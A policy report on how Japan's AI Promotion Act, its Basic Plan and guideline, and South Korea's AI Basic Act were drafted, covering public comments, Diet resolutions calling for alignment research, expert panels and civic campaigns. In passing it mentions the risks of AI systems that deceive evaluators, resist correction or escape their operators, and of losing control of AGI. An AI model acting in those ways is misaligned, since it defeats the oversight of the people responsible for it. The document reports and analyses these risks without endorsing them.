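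According to the Cabinet Office, individuals wrote mostly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and the need for regulation. Many wanted penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data and watermarks on AI-generated images. They also wanted the government's study group to include or hear from people whose work companies use as training data. Organisations wrote mostly about investigations and certification, and many asked the government to keep both light.

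Some companies discussed how a law might single out the most capable models. Salesforce expected the EU's compute threshold to change, and thought computation should be an important test but not the only one. Google and NEC did not want rules to depend on a model's size. JEITA wanted Japan to stay consistent with other countries, including on computation, while Meta wanted the government to justify any criterion that other countries did not use. All the comments that officials published on this question came from companies and their associations, so there is no public sign that the study group received independent advice on it.

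### JEITA on loss of control, NICT on safety research

JEITA, which represents electronics and technology companies, submitted the comment on AGI. It agreed with the study group that existing laws deal with many risks of AI. It wrote that if the government considered a new law, the law should focus on the two risks for which the draft's table listed no existing laws: harmful interaction between people and AI, and loss of control of AGI.

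Officials replied that they would take JEITA's idea as an opinion and use it as a reference for future policy. They gave the same reply to most of the comments they published, so it is weak evidence of what they thought of the idea.

JEITA, an industry body, was probably not trying to start a campaign on catastrophic risk. It also asked for rules that start-ups could afford, simpler evaluations for low-risk uses, and an explanation whenever the government preferred a law to voluntary action. A law that only filled gaps would have left most existing products unaffected. Whatever its motive, JEITA made a good argument that any new law should start with the gaps the study group itself had found.

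One individual had suggested the suicide law that officials used to fill the first of these gaps. In the published comments, nobody named a law that would cover loss of control.

NICT commented on the freedom to do safety research. It warned that excessive regulation could obstruct researchers who build badly behaved models or attack existing ones, for example by bypassing their restrictions. It also asked the government to ensure that researchers could reverse-engineer companies' models and publish the weaknesses they found. It proposed following the usual practice in computer security, in which researchers tell the company first and publish only after it has fixed the problem. It also wanted some protection for researchers and their employers in case a company accused them of disrupting its business.

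Alignment researchers might make a request like NICT's, but NICT belongs to the state and its staff are not outside experts. The draft already contained a sentence on legitimate safety research, so NICT was asking for more detail on something the study group had accepted in principle. A company called Chiteki Rieki argued against any exemption for AI research. Officials noted both opinions and kept the sentence without adding the protections NICT wanted.

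### Small corrections and large demands

JEITA and NICT were each more successful with a different comment. Officials accepted JEITA's suggestion that the introduction mention scientific discovery and human creativity among the benefits of AI, and NICT's update to a passage on the Global Partnership on AI.

Other successful comments were just as modest. NEC corrected the name of an international document and pointed out that an accident that has already happened can be prevented only from recurring, not from "occurrence". The AI Governance Association asked officials to clarify the phrase "laws without regulation". An individual noted that AI can harm workers throughout their employment, not just when a company hires or dismisses them, and officials revised the table of risks. These commenters identified a specific passage and explained what was wrong with it, and the corrections did not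 commit the government to anything.

Officials conceded much less to larger demands. In response to calls for regulation and penalties, they added examples of what the future guideline might cover, such as reducing harmful output and making training data suitably transparent. They also added cases in which existing criminal law had dealt with misuse of AI. In response to calls for compulsory labels, they wrote that such duties existed elsewhere, but did not propose one for Japan. The large number of individual comments may have helped to get these passages added, but it did not lead to a law with penalties.

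One company's request resembles the wording of Article 16, which focuses on harm that has already happened. Microsoft wrote that if companies had to report accidents to the government, the duty should cover only confirmed accidents, not potential ones or near misses. Officials merely noted the request. The exclusion would matter for catastrophic risk, since a near miss may be the only warning. But Microsoft was discussing companies' reports, while Article 16 is about the government's own investigations. The bill was also already in draft, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the wording.

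An alignment researcher could probably have had a sentence or two accepted in this round. One commenter got the suicide law added to the table with a single short suggestion. A similarly precise comment might have added weapons of mass destruction to the list of risks, which omitted them, or explained what losing control of an AI system would involve. A comment would have been much less likely to produce compulsory tests, since the far more numerous calls for penalties had little effect.

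### Loss of control in the later rounds

Officials stopped naming the organisations that commented in the four later rounds, so it is harder to tell who took part. They also published only a small share of the comments: 25 of 603 on the plan outline, 48 of 352 on the guideline outline, 44 of 377 on the draft guideline and 24 of 8,774 on the revised plan. ALIGN or another safety group may have commented without the published records showing it. None of the published comments mentions superintelligence or AGI, but a few discuss closely related subjects.

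In the Cabinet Office's summary of comments on the plan outline, one person worried about AI in defence and asked for clear safety standards, a guarantee that humans would make the final decision, and measures to stop AI from running out of control. Officials noted the comment and said they would bear it in mind for the guideline too. Another person wanted the government to consider the welfare and rights of AI systems. Officials noted this as well and cited the plan's promise to leave nobody behind in an AI society, which refers to people. Two commenters supported a larger role for J-AISI, and officials thanked them for agreeing.

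Officials were more willing to change the plan in response to comments on industry and regional policy. They added references to expanding overseas and working with other countries, a footnote on good practice in local government, and another on regional projects. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association led by Hiroshi Mikitani, complained that the whole outline lacked a sense of crisis. It feared that Japan would lose the competition in AI, as it had in cloud computing.

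The commenter who most influenced the wording on human control wanted less of it. The guideline outline had listed human decision-making as part of a "human-centred" approach. In the summary of that round, the commenter objects that people would become a bottleneck, that AI might soon make better decisions than they do, and that society should make more use of its judgement. In response, officials specified in the draft that people decide the scope and conditions in which AI is used. This is easier to apply to a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, but it could also let a person set the limits once and check little afterwards. No published comment argued for a stricter version.

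Another commenter on the guideline outline wanted the government to drastically strengthen J-AISI and give it a clear role in independent checks of the AI that public bodies use. Officials noted the idea and pointed to their existing procurement guidance.

Officials defended one safety passage against an industry request. A footnote in the draft guideline recommended several kinds of tests, including independent tests by outsiders and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). JANE thought the footnote was mainly about security, and asked the government to cover measures against particular risks in a separate document. Officials replied that the footnote covered every kind of risk, including risks to fairness and safety. They would not drop safety language just because a business group disliked it, but this is not evidence that safety researchers had put it there. The guideline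 has to follow international norms, and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI recommends the same combination of tests.

Rights holders made more progress, partly because they kept commenting. In December, one group welcomed new passages in the draft guideline about the sources of training data, ways to identify AI-generated material and the involvement of stakeholders. It said these matched its requests from two weeks earlier, and promised to keep asking for the rest. After the December round, officials rewrote a footnote on training data to state that developers should respond to requests for disclosure as far as possible, and should discuss them sincerely even when trade secrets are at stake. They refused to make watermarks compulsory. Rights holders had not got the law they wanted, but by January 2026 the government was drafting a code about their concerns. The draft covered generative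 AI and intellectual property and referred to the AI Promotion Act, and JANE commented on it too.

By June 2026 the government was revising the Basic Plan, and its draft already discussed the growing risks from "high-performance AI". The comments in the official summary are mostly about personal data, state surveillance, data centres and creators' rights. Several deal with agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own), which the draft had called "autonomously acting AI". One commenter complained that this sounded as if people were leaving decisions entirely to the AI, and officials changed the term to "agent-type AI". The new term may be more accurate, but it is also less alarming, and the change does not limit what the systems may do.

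Two other published comments were about how closely people should supervise such agents, and whether a person should approve each step or watch and be able to step in. Both commenters wanted the government to set the level of supervision according to the risk. Officials agreed that this was important and said they would consider it in later guidelines. One comment matches JANE's submission almost word for word. JANE also argued there that companies that follow official guidelines should face less liability when something goes wrong. The other commenter hoped that clear rules would stop companies from being too cautious. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and neither comment dealt with the separate problem of a system that resists supervision.

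JANE also warned that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws by themselves, and that this had become a realistic threat. It recommended better protection for data while computers are processing it, but did not ask for tests or limits on the models. This comment is not among the 24 that officials published.

The published selection also omits commenters' names, so readers can't tell who supported what. In JIPA (2026), for instance, the Japan Intellectual Property Association backed J-AISI's cooperation with its American and British counterparts, and said that AI needs guidelines and technical measures instead of rigid regulation. Officials printed only the association's words in support of international work on AI safety, without its name.

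### A week or less to respond

The first consultation lasted four weeks, and the others lasted seven days or less. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association wrote in November 2025 that such a short period made it doubt whether the government meant to respect public opinion. Several individuals made the same complaint. Officials replied that they had to finish the plan and the guideline by the end of the year. They later added that they had been as careful as time allowed by consulting the public on both the outline and the draft of the guideline.

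In December, JANE asked for about a month to comment. It also complained that officials had published the results of the first guideline round on the same day they opened the second, so companies could not see how the earlier comments had changed the text before they had to comment again. The second round closed on 11 December, and the government adopted the guideline eight days later.

The comment period in June 2026 was even shorter. The Cabinet Office issued its call for comments on a Friday and closed it the following Tuesday night, leaving three working days. Letters were due on Monday. Comments had to be in Japanese, which also made it harder for foreign safety researchers to take part. Even so, the round drew about 1,750 comments a day, compared with about 160 a day in the first consultation.

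JANE protested again. Its English summary, *Submitted Comments on the "AI Basic Plan (Draft)"* (2026), called the consultation period "insufficient" and said that the government could not transform society with AI without working with industry. Officials again blamed the timetable, but this time they also said they wanted to create more ways to hear from industry, including individual meetings. The published replies contain no similar offer to researchers or civic groups.

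Short consultations may therefore push the real discussion into private meetings, where companies have an advantage. Some companies saw the opposite problem. One commenter argued in December that individual rights holders can respond quickly while AI companies need time for internal approval, so the results of a short consultation may be biased against business. This argument has some merit, but organisations still submitted 153 comments in five days in June, not far below the 171 they had submitted on the plan outline in seven. They could also make recommendations after a consultation closed. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, dated its recommendations on the revised plan 10 July, 17 days after the consultation had closed (BSA, 2026).

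Five days is very little time for a small group of safety researchers to read a draft of about 20 pages, agree on a position and write comments on particular lines. Even JANE, which has its own policy department, said in the first of its 25 numbered comments that it had not had enough time.

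## The Diet's call for alignment research and what the AI Basic Plan did with it

The Diet debated the AI bill in April and May 2025. The Cabinet Committees of both houses approved the bill, and each attached a supplementary resolution, a non-binding statement on how the government should apply a law. Both committees called for research on AI alignment in the first point of their resolutions. The government had two chances to respond, in the first AI Basic Plan of December 2025 and in the revised plan of July 2026.

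A supplementary resolution does not change the bill. Courts do not enforce it, and the government need not spend anything on it. Its main use is political. Members can quote it when they question ministers, and officials can cite it in budget talks to seek money for a project.

The upper house's resolution can also affect how people read the law. In *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), Nakayama, a researcher at Waseda University, cites it to explain how the government should use its power to investigate and advise companies. Nakayama cites it again to argue that the Act's review clause reflects a risk-based approach to regulation. That argument depends heavily on the resolution, since the clause itself mentions only international trends and social and economic change.

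### Fifteen points from the lower house

In the first point of the lower house committee's resolution, members told the government to respect human dignity and to promote research and development "from the standpoint of AI alignment". They defined alignment much as researchers do, but included human ethics as well as values and purposes.

An alignment researcher could cite this in a grant application, but the wording could mean either that the state should fund alignment as a field or only that AI developers should keep human values in mind. Under the second reading, a company that trains a customer service chatbot to be polite could claim to follow the Diet's request. Members did not specify a ministry, budget or deadline.

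Three other requests would suit people worried about catastrophic risk. Members asked the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignore its guidance on matters that could pose grave risks. They asked it to set up a diverse body of experts soon, including people who know about AI's ethical, legal and social problems. They also asked it to consider regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

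The condition for regulation is hard to meet because it requires that a new risk has already become apparent and that neither laws nor guidelines can deal with it. The study group had found no existing law covering loss of control over AGI, but the government could reply that this risk had not yet appeared, or that a guideline would cover it. Waiting for a risk to appear makes sense for a faulty hiring tool, but much less sense when the first clear example might be a disaster.

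Much of the resolution favours industry. Members wanted the plan and the guideline to consider the benefits of adopting AI as well as the need to minimise risk. They asked for support for Japanese-language models, fewer barriers for start-ups, and more money for research and training. They also wanted companies that report on their AI under the G7's Hiroshima framework not to have to report the same things twice. Even in the point about companies that ignore guidance, members first told the government to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy burdens or demands for disclosure.

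### The votes and the debate

Sources give different dates for the lower house committee's vote. The government's copy of the resolution is dated 24 April 2025, but Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), dated 20 April, reports that the committee passed the bill on 18 April. Because the article predates 24 April, 18 April is the better date. The date on the resolution is probably that of the vote in the full lower house.

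The Liberal Democratic Party, its coalition partner Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai, voted for the bill in committee. The Japanese Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against it. The coalition had lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes in the full chamber. Opposition parties often ask for a supplementary resolution in return for their support, which may explain why the same text contains both tougher measures and light burdens.

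Before the vote, the Communist member Tetsuya Shiokawa called for a ban on military uses of AI. According to Japan Press Weekly, he cited joint Japanese and American research on AI for uncrewed aircraft that would fly with fighter jets. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge of the bill, replied that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa wanted a promise not to use AI for military purposes at all, but the government included the use of AI in defence in both versions of the Basic Plan.

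It is unclear who proposed the sentence on alignment, or whether outside researchers testified or briefed members about it. Neither resolution names its drafters or their advisers. Alignment is a specialist term, so the idea probably came from someone who knew the field, but that could equally have been a party adviser, an official or a researcher. Takahashi's AI Alignment Network is an obvious candidate, but having "alignment" in its name does not prove it was involved.

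The upper house committee's resolution of 27 May has 20 points. Members repeated the alignment sentence word for word and added requests on topics including jobs, data centres and careless staff cuts.

| Subject | Lower house committee | Upper house committee |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Point 1 | Point 1, in the same words |
| Technology to reduce risks such as bias and disinformation | No separate point | Point 12 |
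| Light burdens on companies under investigation | Point 9 | Point 13 |
| Companies that ignore guidance | Point 9, for grave risks | Point 14, with foreign companies added |
| Early detection of possible accidents | No separate point | Point 14 |
| Diverse expert body | Point 13 | Point 18 |
| Risk-based regulation of new risks | Point 14 | Point 19 |

The upper house committee's request for early detection matters most for catastrophic risk. The committee asked officials to share information with companies in normal times and to quickly spot both accidents and the possibility of accidents. Article 16 had narrowed the study group's recommendation on likely problems, and the request restored part of it, but without legal force.

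The full upper house passed the bill by majority vote the next day (The Japan News, *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025).

### The expert panel and the first plan

The government soon set up the expert panel the Diet had requested, and it first met on 19 September 2025. The panel includes lawyers and governance researchers, which fits the request fairly well, because Diet members had asked for knowledge of ethical, legal and social problems and had not mentioned technical safety.

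The panel discussed the outline of the plan and guideline on 4 November. Most of the members' remarks concerned adoption, investment, skills and targets. Naoto Ikegai, the law professor from Hitotsubashi University, made the fullest case for safety. According to the minutes, Ikegai wanted numerical targets for safety as well as for the use of AI, and a system for checking whether companies followed the guideline. Ikegai also proposed more specific guidance and progress reports for providers whose AI or models greatly affect people's lives. This came close to asking for special treatment of the most capable models, although Ikegai's criterion was a model's effect on people rather than how dangerous it might be.

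Akiko Murakami, the head of J-AISI, made the only recorded mention of AGI, saying Japan should prepare for it in the medium to long term. Murakami then argued that J-AISI should look beyond safety, since the real aim was to strengthen the country through innovation. Miho Naganuma of NEC supported a risk-based approach but warned against excessive regulation, and wanted technical solutions to take priority wherever they could reduce a risk.

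Two other members asked for changes in wording, and later versions matched their requests. Yuko Harayama wanted the plan to cover dependence on AI, emotional manipulation and effects on mental health, and an outline dated 20 November listed "excessive dependence" among the main risks. The lawyer Jun Okada questioned whether the guideline should treat fairness and safety as a single item and complained that its definitions of transparency and accountability were vague. On 20 November officials still grouped fairness with safety and transparency with accountability, but the finished guideline lists all four separately.

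Okada's influence is hard to establish even with the minutes and two versions of the text, because the government consulted the public between the outline and the final guideline, and a commenter may have raised the same point. Harayama's request is easier to trace because the outline came out before that consultation. Members did not always succeed. Harayama and Arisa Ema both objected to describing Japan's AI policy as a "counter-offensive", but officials kept the phrase in the outline.

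Officials also wrote in the outline that "not using AI" was the greatest risk. Japan's private investment in AI had grown to about $0.9 billion in 2024, but the country had slipped two places to fourteenth in the world. The outline's list of risks from AI itself included mistakes, false output, cyberattacks, discrimination, crime, disinformation and job losses, but not people losing control of AI.

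The panel met again on 5 December, after the first week of public comments. Ikegai repeated the call for monitoring and suggested linking the guideline to government procurement and to investigations under Article 16. Murakami agreed that companies needed clear guidance first and wanted officials to consider legal changes at the same time. Yosuke Okada of ABEJA thought the plan balanced innovation and risk very well. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony asked officials to respond carefully to the public's caution but to focus more on growth and technical breakthroughs. The minutes record no call for compulsory tests of powerful models. The members left the final wording of both texts to the chair, Yutaka Matsuo.

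The headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December, and the cabinet adopted the plan four days later. In the version of the plan put to the headquarters, the section on governance is about two pages long, similar to the sections on using and developing AI, but it covers several subjects, including international cooperation, investigations and the future of J-AISI.

The guideline applies to everyone who develops or uses AI, from research institutes to ordinary citizens. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 list its ten elements: human-centredness, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. Under the guideline, companies and research institutes should set up a system for governing their AI, be open about it, use technology to make it sufficiently safe, and respect the people whose data they use. The government describes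 all of this as voluntary.

A hospital and the developer of a frontier model can both follow such broad advice, but it doesn't specify how safe either one's systems must be. Naganuma raised a similar problem in December, predicting arguments over what level of care the guideline required and what companies would have to change. Naganuma proposed making the benefits of good conduct clear. For a company whose model might help someone build a weapon, that would work only if the benefits exceeded the profits from an early release.

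### Doubling the staff of J-AISI

The plan to strengthen J-AISI is the most concrete result for safety. In November, Ikegai proposed measuring the institute's budget and staff against those of its American and European counterparts. Murakami said its staffing fell short of the British institute's. In December, Murakami asked the government to aim to double the institute's staff and budget. In the first AI Basic Plan, the government promised to strengthen J-AISI "fundamentally". The Cabinet Office now plans to roughly double the institute's staff, using the British institute as the benchmark.

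The government already wanted to go in the same direction as the panel, so this is a less clear success for the panel than it looks. Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, opened the November meeting by saying that the government should speed up the strengthening of J-AISI. She mentioned that the institute dated from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's time as minister for science and technology policy, and that it had just signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. Ikegai and Murakami did not have to persuade a reluctant government, though they may have helped to settle the size of the increase.

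Murakami was also asking for resources for the institute Murakami runs, so the most successful safety request on the panel came from the head of a state body. This does not make the request wrong, and an official who knows an institute is short of people should say so. Ikegai, an outsider, supported the request independently, though as a lawyer interested in making the guideline work.

A subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was more ambitious. In an urgent proposal of 19 December, it called for developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release. J-AISI would rely on other institutes and private bodies at first, and later do the evaluations itself. Researchers on catastrophic risk typically ask for tests of this kind. But J-AISI could evaluate a model only if its developer asked, so a company with something to hide could choose not to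 ask.

More staff may not lead J-AISI to do more work on severe risks. If it also takes on the other jobs proposed for it, the extra people may have little time for questions such as whether a model could deceive its evaluators. Ren Ito of Sakana AI supported giving J-AISI a role beyond safety, as long as the government first decided which tasks it should take on. Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY wanted it to help with privacy, copyright and cyberattacks. Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo thought the government needed a separate think tank to monitor AI policy as a whole. Murakami opposed new organisations because Japan had too few specialists to staff them.

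By April 2026, Murakami had a clearer idea of J-AISI's role, placing it at "line 1.5" of the three lines of defence that companies often use in risk management. The first line is the people who run a system, the second is the people who manage its risks, and the third is the auditors who check both. At line 1.5, J-AISI would work with companies and ministries to decide what AI may and may not do. According to the minutes of the April meeting, Murakami also argued that the state must be able to measure AI and defend the public against AI that threatens it. Working closely with companies should give J-AISI better information, but helping to develop a system's rules may make it harder for the institute to criticise the result.

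J-AISI can build on its published guides to AI evaluation and red-teaming, and on the joint testing it leads in the international network of safety institutes. It still has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

### Agents and frontier models in the revised plan

Officials began revising the plan less than four months after the cabinet adopted it, mainly because of the rapid spread of agentic AI. At the panel's meeting on 9 April 2026, members discussed human control more directly than they had in the autumn.

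Harayama warned that people could end up "out of the loop" as AI spread through society. Companies were already using multi-agent systems, and people might be unable to act when they could no longer understand such systems. Harayama mainly proposed an educational response, with more attention to human judgement and to what children learn from AI. The government took this up in the revised plan, promising to strengthen "people skills and humanness", including critical thinking and judgement. These skills may help people use an agent sensibly, but they would not stop an agent that was working against its users.

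Yosuke Okada, who heads an AI company and had praised the first plan's balance, went further than the academics. He said that AI was nearing a point of no return and that the government should consider making safety mechanisms mandatory, with AI rather than people ensuring safety. His proposal depends on alignment, because an AI that oversees other AI is useful only if people can trust it.

Ikegai, a member of the government's panel, argued that the government should keep improving the Act. He noted that Article 16 relies on companies to provide information voluntarily, and said that as AI became part of society's infrastructure, officials would need to find ways to make their advice and requests for information more effective. He was still describing this as an open problem almost a year after the lower house committee had asked for effective measures against companies that ignored guidance.

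The government accepted the general point about review when it replied to comments on the draft. Officials quoted the plan's promise to keep reviewing AI rules, "including the AI Act", as high-performance AI makes risks more complex and serious. This promise is consistent with Ikegai's argument and the Diet's request for constant review, but it only commits the government to review the law, not to make any particular change.

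The plan addressed frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity risk. Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura Internet told the April meeting that AI could find and attack unknown bugs within tens of minutes of a firmware release, too fast for people to defend against. In June, Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that the draft highlighted the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government also intended to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. Tanaka had raised a similar concern, but Claude Mythos, which worried governments abroad, is a likelier cause of the draft's focus than one member's remark.

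The panel met again on 26 June, three days after the short public consultation on the draft closed. Murakami and Harayama, who had spoken in April about threatening AI and the limits of human control, do not appear on the attendance list. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), in its official translation, describes agents that could find weaknesses in computer systems, then plan, carry out and correct an attack. It also mentions unclear responsibility, effects on jobs and human relationships, and too much dependence on AI. The government's response is "responsible agile governance", which combines law, technical controls and better management. The technical controls include building control functions into the design of AI, which could cover some work on alignment. For cyberattacks, the government wants executives to take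 charge of reducing risks and organisations to use frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses faster.

This is a real change from the November 2025 list of risks, because the government now treats autonomous AI as a possible source of serious harm, not only as a tool that people might misuse. But in the passage on risks it does not discuss agents that resist correction or escape their operators. It describes "AI creating AI" only as a sign of technical progress, although researchers who worry about loss of control see AI that improves AI as one of the main dangers.

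The government also left itself room to decide what safety requires. When a commenter asked what "trustworthy AI" meant, officials answered that it was AI people could use safely and with confidence because its risks had been dealt with. They added that its precise form would change with technology, unknown risks and society's tolerance. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard for judging the plan.

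### Money, duties and the alignment sentence

The parts of the resolutions that favoured AI adoption have produced results. The government is giving 180,000 of its employees access to GENAI, its generative AI platform. In December 2025, the education ministry told the panel that a supplementary budget had provided large sums for using AI in science. Companies also have at least part of the single reporting system they wanted. Naganuma welcomed the fact that the guideline included elements of the Hiroshima framework. The Japan AI Safety Institute counted 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, that had reported under the framework by March 2026.

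Japan's main commitment of resources to AI safety is doubling J-AISI's staff. Onoda told the panel in April 2026 that work on this was under way, but the Cabinet Office still described it as a plan in July. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set aside 40 million yen (about US$250,000) for a study of AI governance, the same as the year before. The money helps keep the government's guidelines for AI businesses up to date. Other ministries have their own budgets, so this is only a small part of what Japan spends on AI safety.

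The requests for tougher treatment of companies have not yet led to new duties. Neither the guideline nor the promise to review the Act lets the government penalize a company that ignores its advice on a grave risk. Some members of the panel saw this as a strength of Japan's approach. Ema, for example, wanted investors to reward companies that governed their AI well, so that companies would have a reason to follow unenforceable rules.

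The Diet's request for alignment research is harder to trace. Alignment does not appear in the Cabinet Office's outlines of the two plans, in the first two chapters of the revised plan, or in the panel's minutes for November, December and April. The closest match is in the November minutes, where the education ministry listed research and development to make generative AI safe among its plans. The communications ministry also mentioned research on a platform for testing whether AI is reliable. Both projects could support alignment research, but neither ministry linked its work to the Diet's request or gave a funding figure for it at the meeting.

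Naganuma wanted technical solutions to take priority over regulation wherever they worked, and the Diet had asked for research into one such solution, alignment. This gave alignment researchers a good argument for funding, because a government that prefers not to regulate has more reason to pay for that research. According to the minutes, nobody on the panel made this argument. The government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being, so researchers will have another chance in 2027.

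## How South Korea's National Assembly wrote the AI Basic Act

Members of South Korea's National Assembly filed their own AI bills, and an Assembly committee combined them into a single text. In Japan, officials drafted the AI bill and the Diet attached its requests at the end. Outsiders therefore had more people to approach in South Korea, where some legislators proposed stricter rules than the AI Basic Act now contains.

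### Four years of bills

The July 2020 bill and eight later ones lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, according to *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a survey by the South Korean law firm Lee & Ko.

Civic groups strongly opposed a December 2022 bill because it would have let companies develop AI first and left regulation for later. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, found the same "promote-first, regulate-later approach" in the government's 2020 AI ethics standards, which favoured self-regulation and warned against unfair burdens on companies.

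In May 2021, 120 civic groups called for AI laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy. The chatbot iLuda was a recent example of what could go wrong. It had made racist remarks, and its training data turned out to include private messages used without consent (Lee, 2025, *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*).

The groups later wrote that their objections had got the permit-first clause deleted before the old Assembly's term ended. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* still listed the clause among the bill's contents in May 2024, so legislators may have agreed to drop it without formally amending the bill. Two bills in the next Assembly revived it. The groups did not include it in their published complaints about the final Act, which suggests that they kept it out. If so, it is their clearest success. Keeping the clause out also helped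 anyone worried about catastrophic risk, since a general rule of permitting first would have been hard to reconcile with a duty to manage a powerful model's dangers in advance.

The new Assembly began its term on 30 May 2024. Only one of the seven legislators behind the failed bill won re-election, so outsiders had to start over with most of the other members. Members had filed 10 AI bills by late September, 11 by late October and 19 by 26 November. Of those 19, Shin & Kim, another law firm, counted five from the ruling People Power Party, 12 from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides.

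When several bills cover the same subject, a standing committee can set them aside and propose its own text, called a "committee alternative". A small subcommittee usually negotiates the wording. Outsiders can persuade a member to file a bill, testify at a hearing, send written opinions, or lobby the subcommittee and the ministry officials who attend its meetings. They have less chance of changing the text once the committee has approved it. The bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which mainly checks how it fits with other laws, and to a vote of the full Assembly.

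A subcommittee of the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee reviewed the AI bills at only two meetings, according to Byoung-il Oh, president of the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, in an article for APC, an international network of digital rights groups. The Ministry of Science and ICT said the law came from more than four years of gathering opinions. Both accounts can be true, because most of those opinions were about earlier bills. The committee approved the merged text on 26 November 2024, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

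### The hearing of 24 September 2024

The committee held its public hearing two months before it merged the bills. Press reports name four witnesses on AI, and three of them wanted a law with light regulation.

Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, wanted a minimal set of standards that legislators could amend as society went on discussing AI, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*. Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* reports that Bae said companies could not neglect trustworthy AI because their survival depended on customers' trust. LG already used a red team to look for weaknesses in its models and reviewed its data for copyright and privacy problems. Bae argued that regulation should prevent misuse without restricting the technology itself.

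Customers' trust gives a company good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but it is a weaker safeguard against a rare disaster that mostly harms other people. Bae's last point is also an argument against any rule based on training computation, because such a rule applies to a model before anyone has misused it. The Assembly still adopted such a rule, and Bae had to apply it when he later became minister of science and ICT.

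Choi Kyoungjin, the Gachon University law professor who later criticised the Act's unclear definitions, wanted a law of basic principles, with detailed rules for each industry elsewhere. Choi also asked for three exceptions to speed up innovation:

- **Personal data:** Developers should be able to train AI on original personal data in a secure setting. The existing "sandbox" for experiments mostly relaxed rules on entering a market, and did not lift legal prohibitions.
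- **Copyright:** Developers should be able to use works for training without asking first, and pay cheap but reasonable compensation afterwards.
- **Public data:** The state should license more of its data to AI companies, which would take responsibility if personal information leaked.

The Act left the first of these matters to South Korea's existing privacy law, so this well-known expert, who had a place at the hearing, did not get everything he wanted either.

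Ko Hwan-gyeong, a lawyer at Lee & Ko, asked the committee to make the law compatible with foreign rules. Ko pointed to the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the American executive order on AI, and warned that a careless definition could make the law apply too widely.

Yoo Seung-ik was the only one of the four who pressed for stronger regulation than the bills contained. He was a research professor at Handong University and deputy director at the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD). He wanted the bills to specify who had to obey, what they had to do, and where people harmed by AI could complain. He also asked for effective enforcement, and cited the National Human Rights Commission's call for an independent supervisory system.

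Neither newspaper reports that any witness discussed catastrophic risk. The Korea Times illustrated civic groups' safety concerns with deepfakes, which were then a national scandal. The Assembly passed a law that same month making it a crime to view sexually explicit deepfakes.

The committee could have found people in South Korea who knew the subject. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (Jeong, 2024), a report from the state-funded research institute ETRI, compared Korean and foreign experts' views on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Experts were asked what most threatened humanity's survival, and about measures such as tests for dangerous capabilities, alignment techniques and a pause in training dangerous models. As in Japan, the people writing the law apparently did not hear in public from any of the researchers studying these questions.

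The hearing was also limited because witnesses were discussing ten separate bills, and nobody had yet written the text that would become law. Choi Min-hee, the committee's chair, urged members to combine the bills. Witnesses who wanted to influence that text had to use written submissions or private contacts.

### What the rights groups demanded

Rights groups had started campaigning before the new Assembly met. On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul AI summit opened, the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, issued a joint statement with other groups. They welcomed the summit's attention to AI's dangers and urged governments to agree on firm international rules to protect safety and human rights.

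On 1 July the groups published an opinion on the new AI legislation. Later that month an alliance of 14 groups was planning to submit its own bill (Choonsik Yoo, 2024, *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill*). The groups also held a press conference outside the Assembly to criticise the Act.

Their most detailed contribution was a 17-page joint opinion of 31 October from Minbyun's committee, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and PSPD. The four groups compared 11 bills clause by clause, so a legislator could easily see which wording they wanted and who had already proposed it.

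The groups wanted the law to ban some uses of AI. They cited European bans on social scoring, face databases built from pictures on the internet, and some police uses of AI. They responded to the argument that it was too early for bans by saying that companies would resist a ban once they had built such systems, and that the money spent on development would be wasted. Researchers on catastrophic risk often make a similar case for acting early, though about different systems.

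The groups' second main demand was for remedies. Most of the bills protected "users", but an AI system can harm people who never use it. A welfare office might use AI to assess someone's claim, or the police might use it to profile a suspect who never finds out. The groups wanted such people to be able to demand an explanation, object to a decision and complain to a regulator independent of the science ministry, which they thought cared too much about promoting industry.

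The groups also wanted penalties for companies that neglected their duties on high-risk AI, which none of the 11 bills included. The ministry had replied that penalties needed social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions didn't need it too.

| Demand in October 2024 | Closest of the 11 bills | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed uses of AI | Kwon Chil-seung's, which left the list to a decree | No ban |
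| Rights and remedies for affected people | Hwang Hee's, for users of high-risk AI | A definition of affected people, but no remedies |
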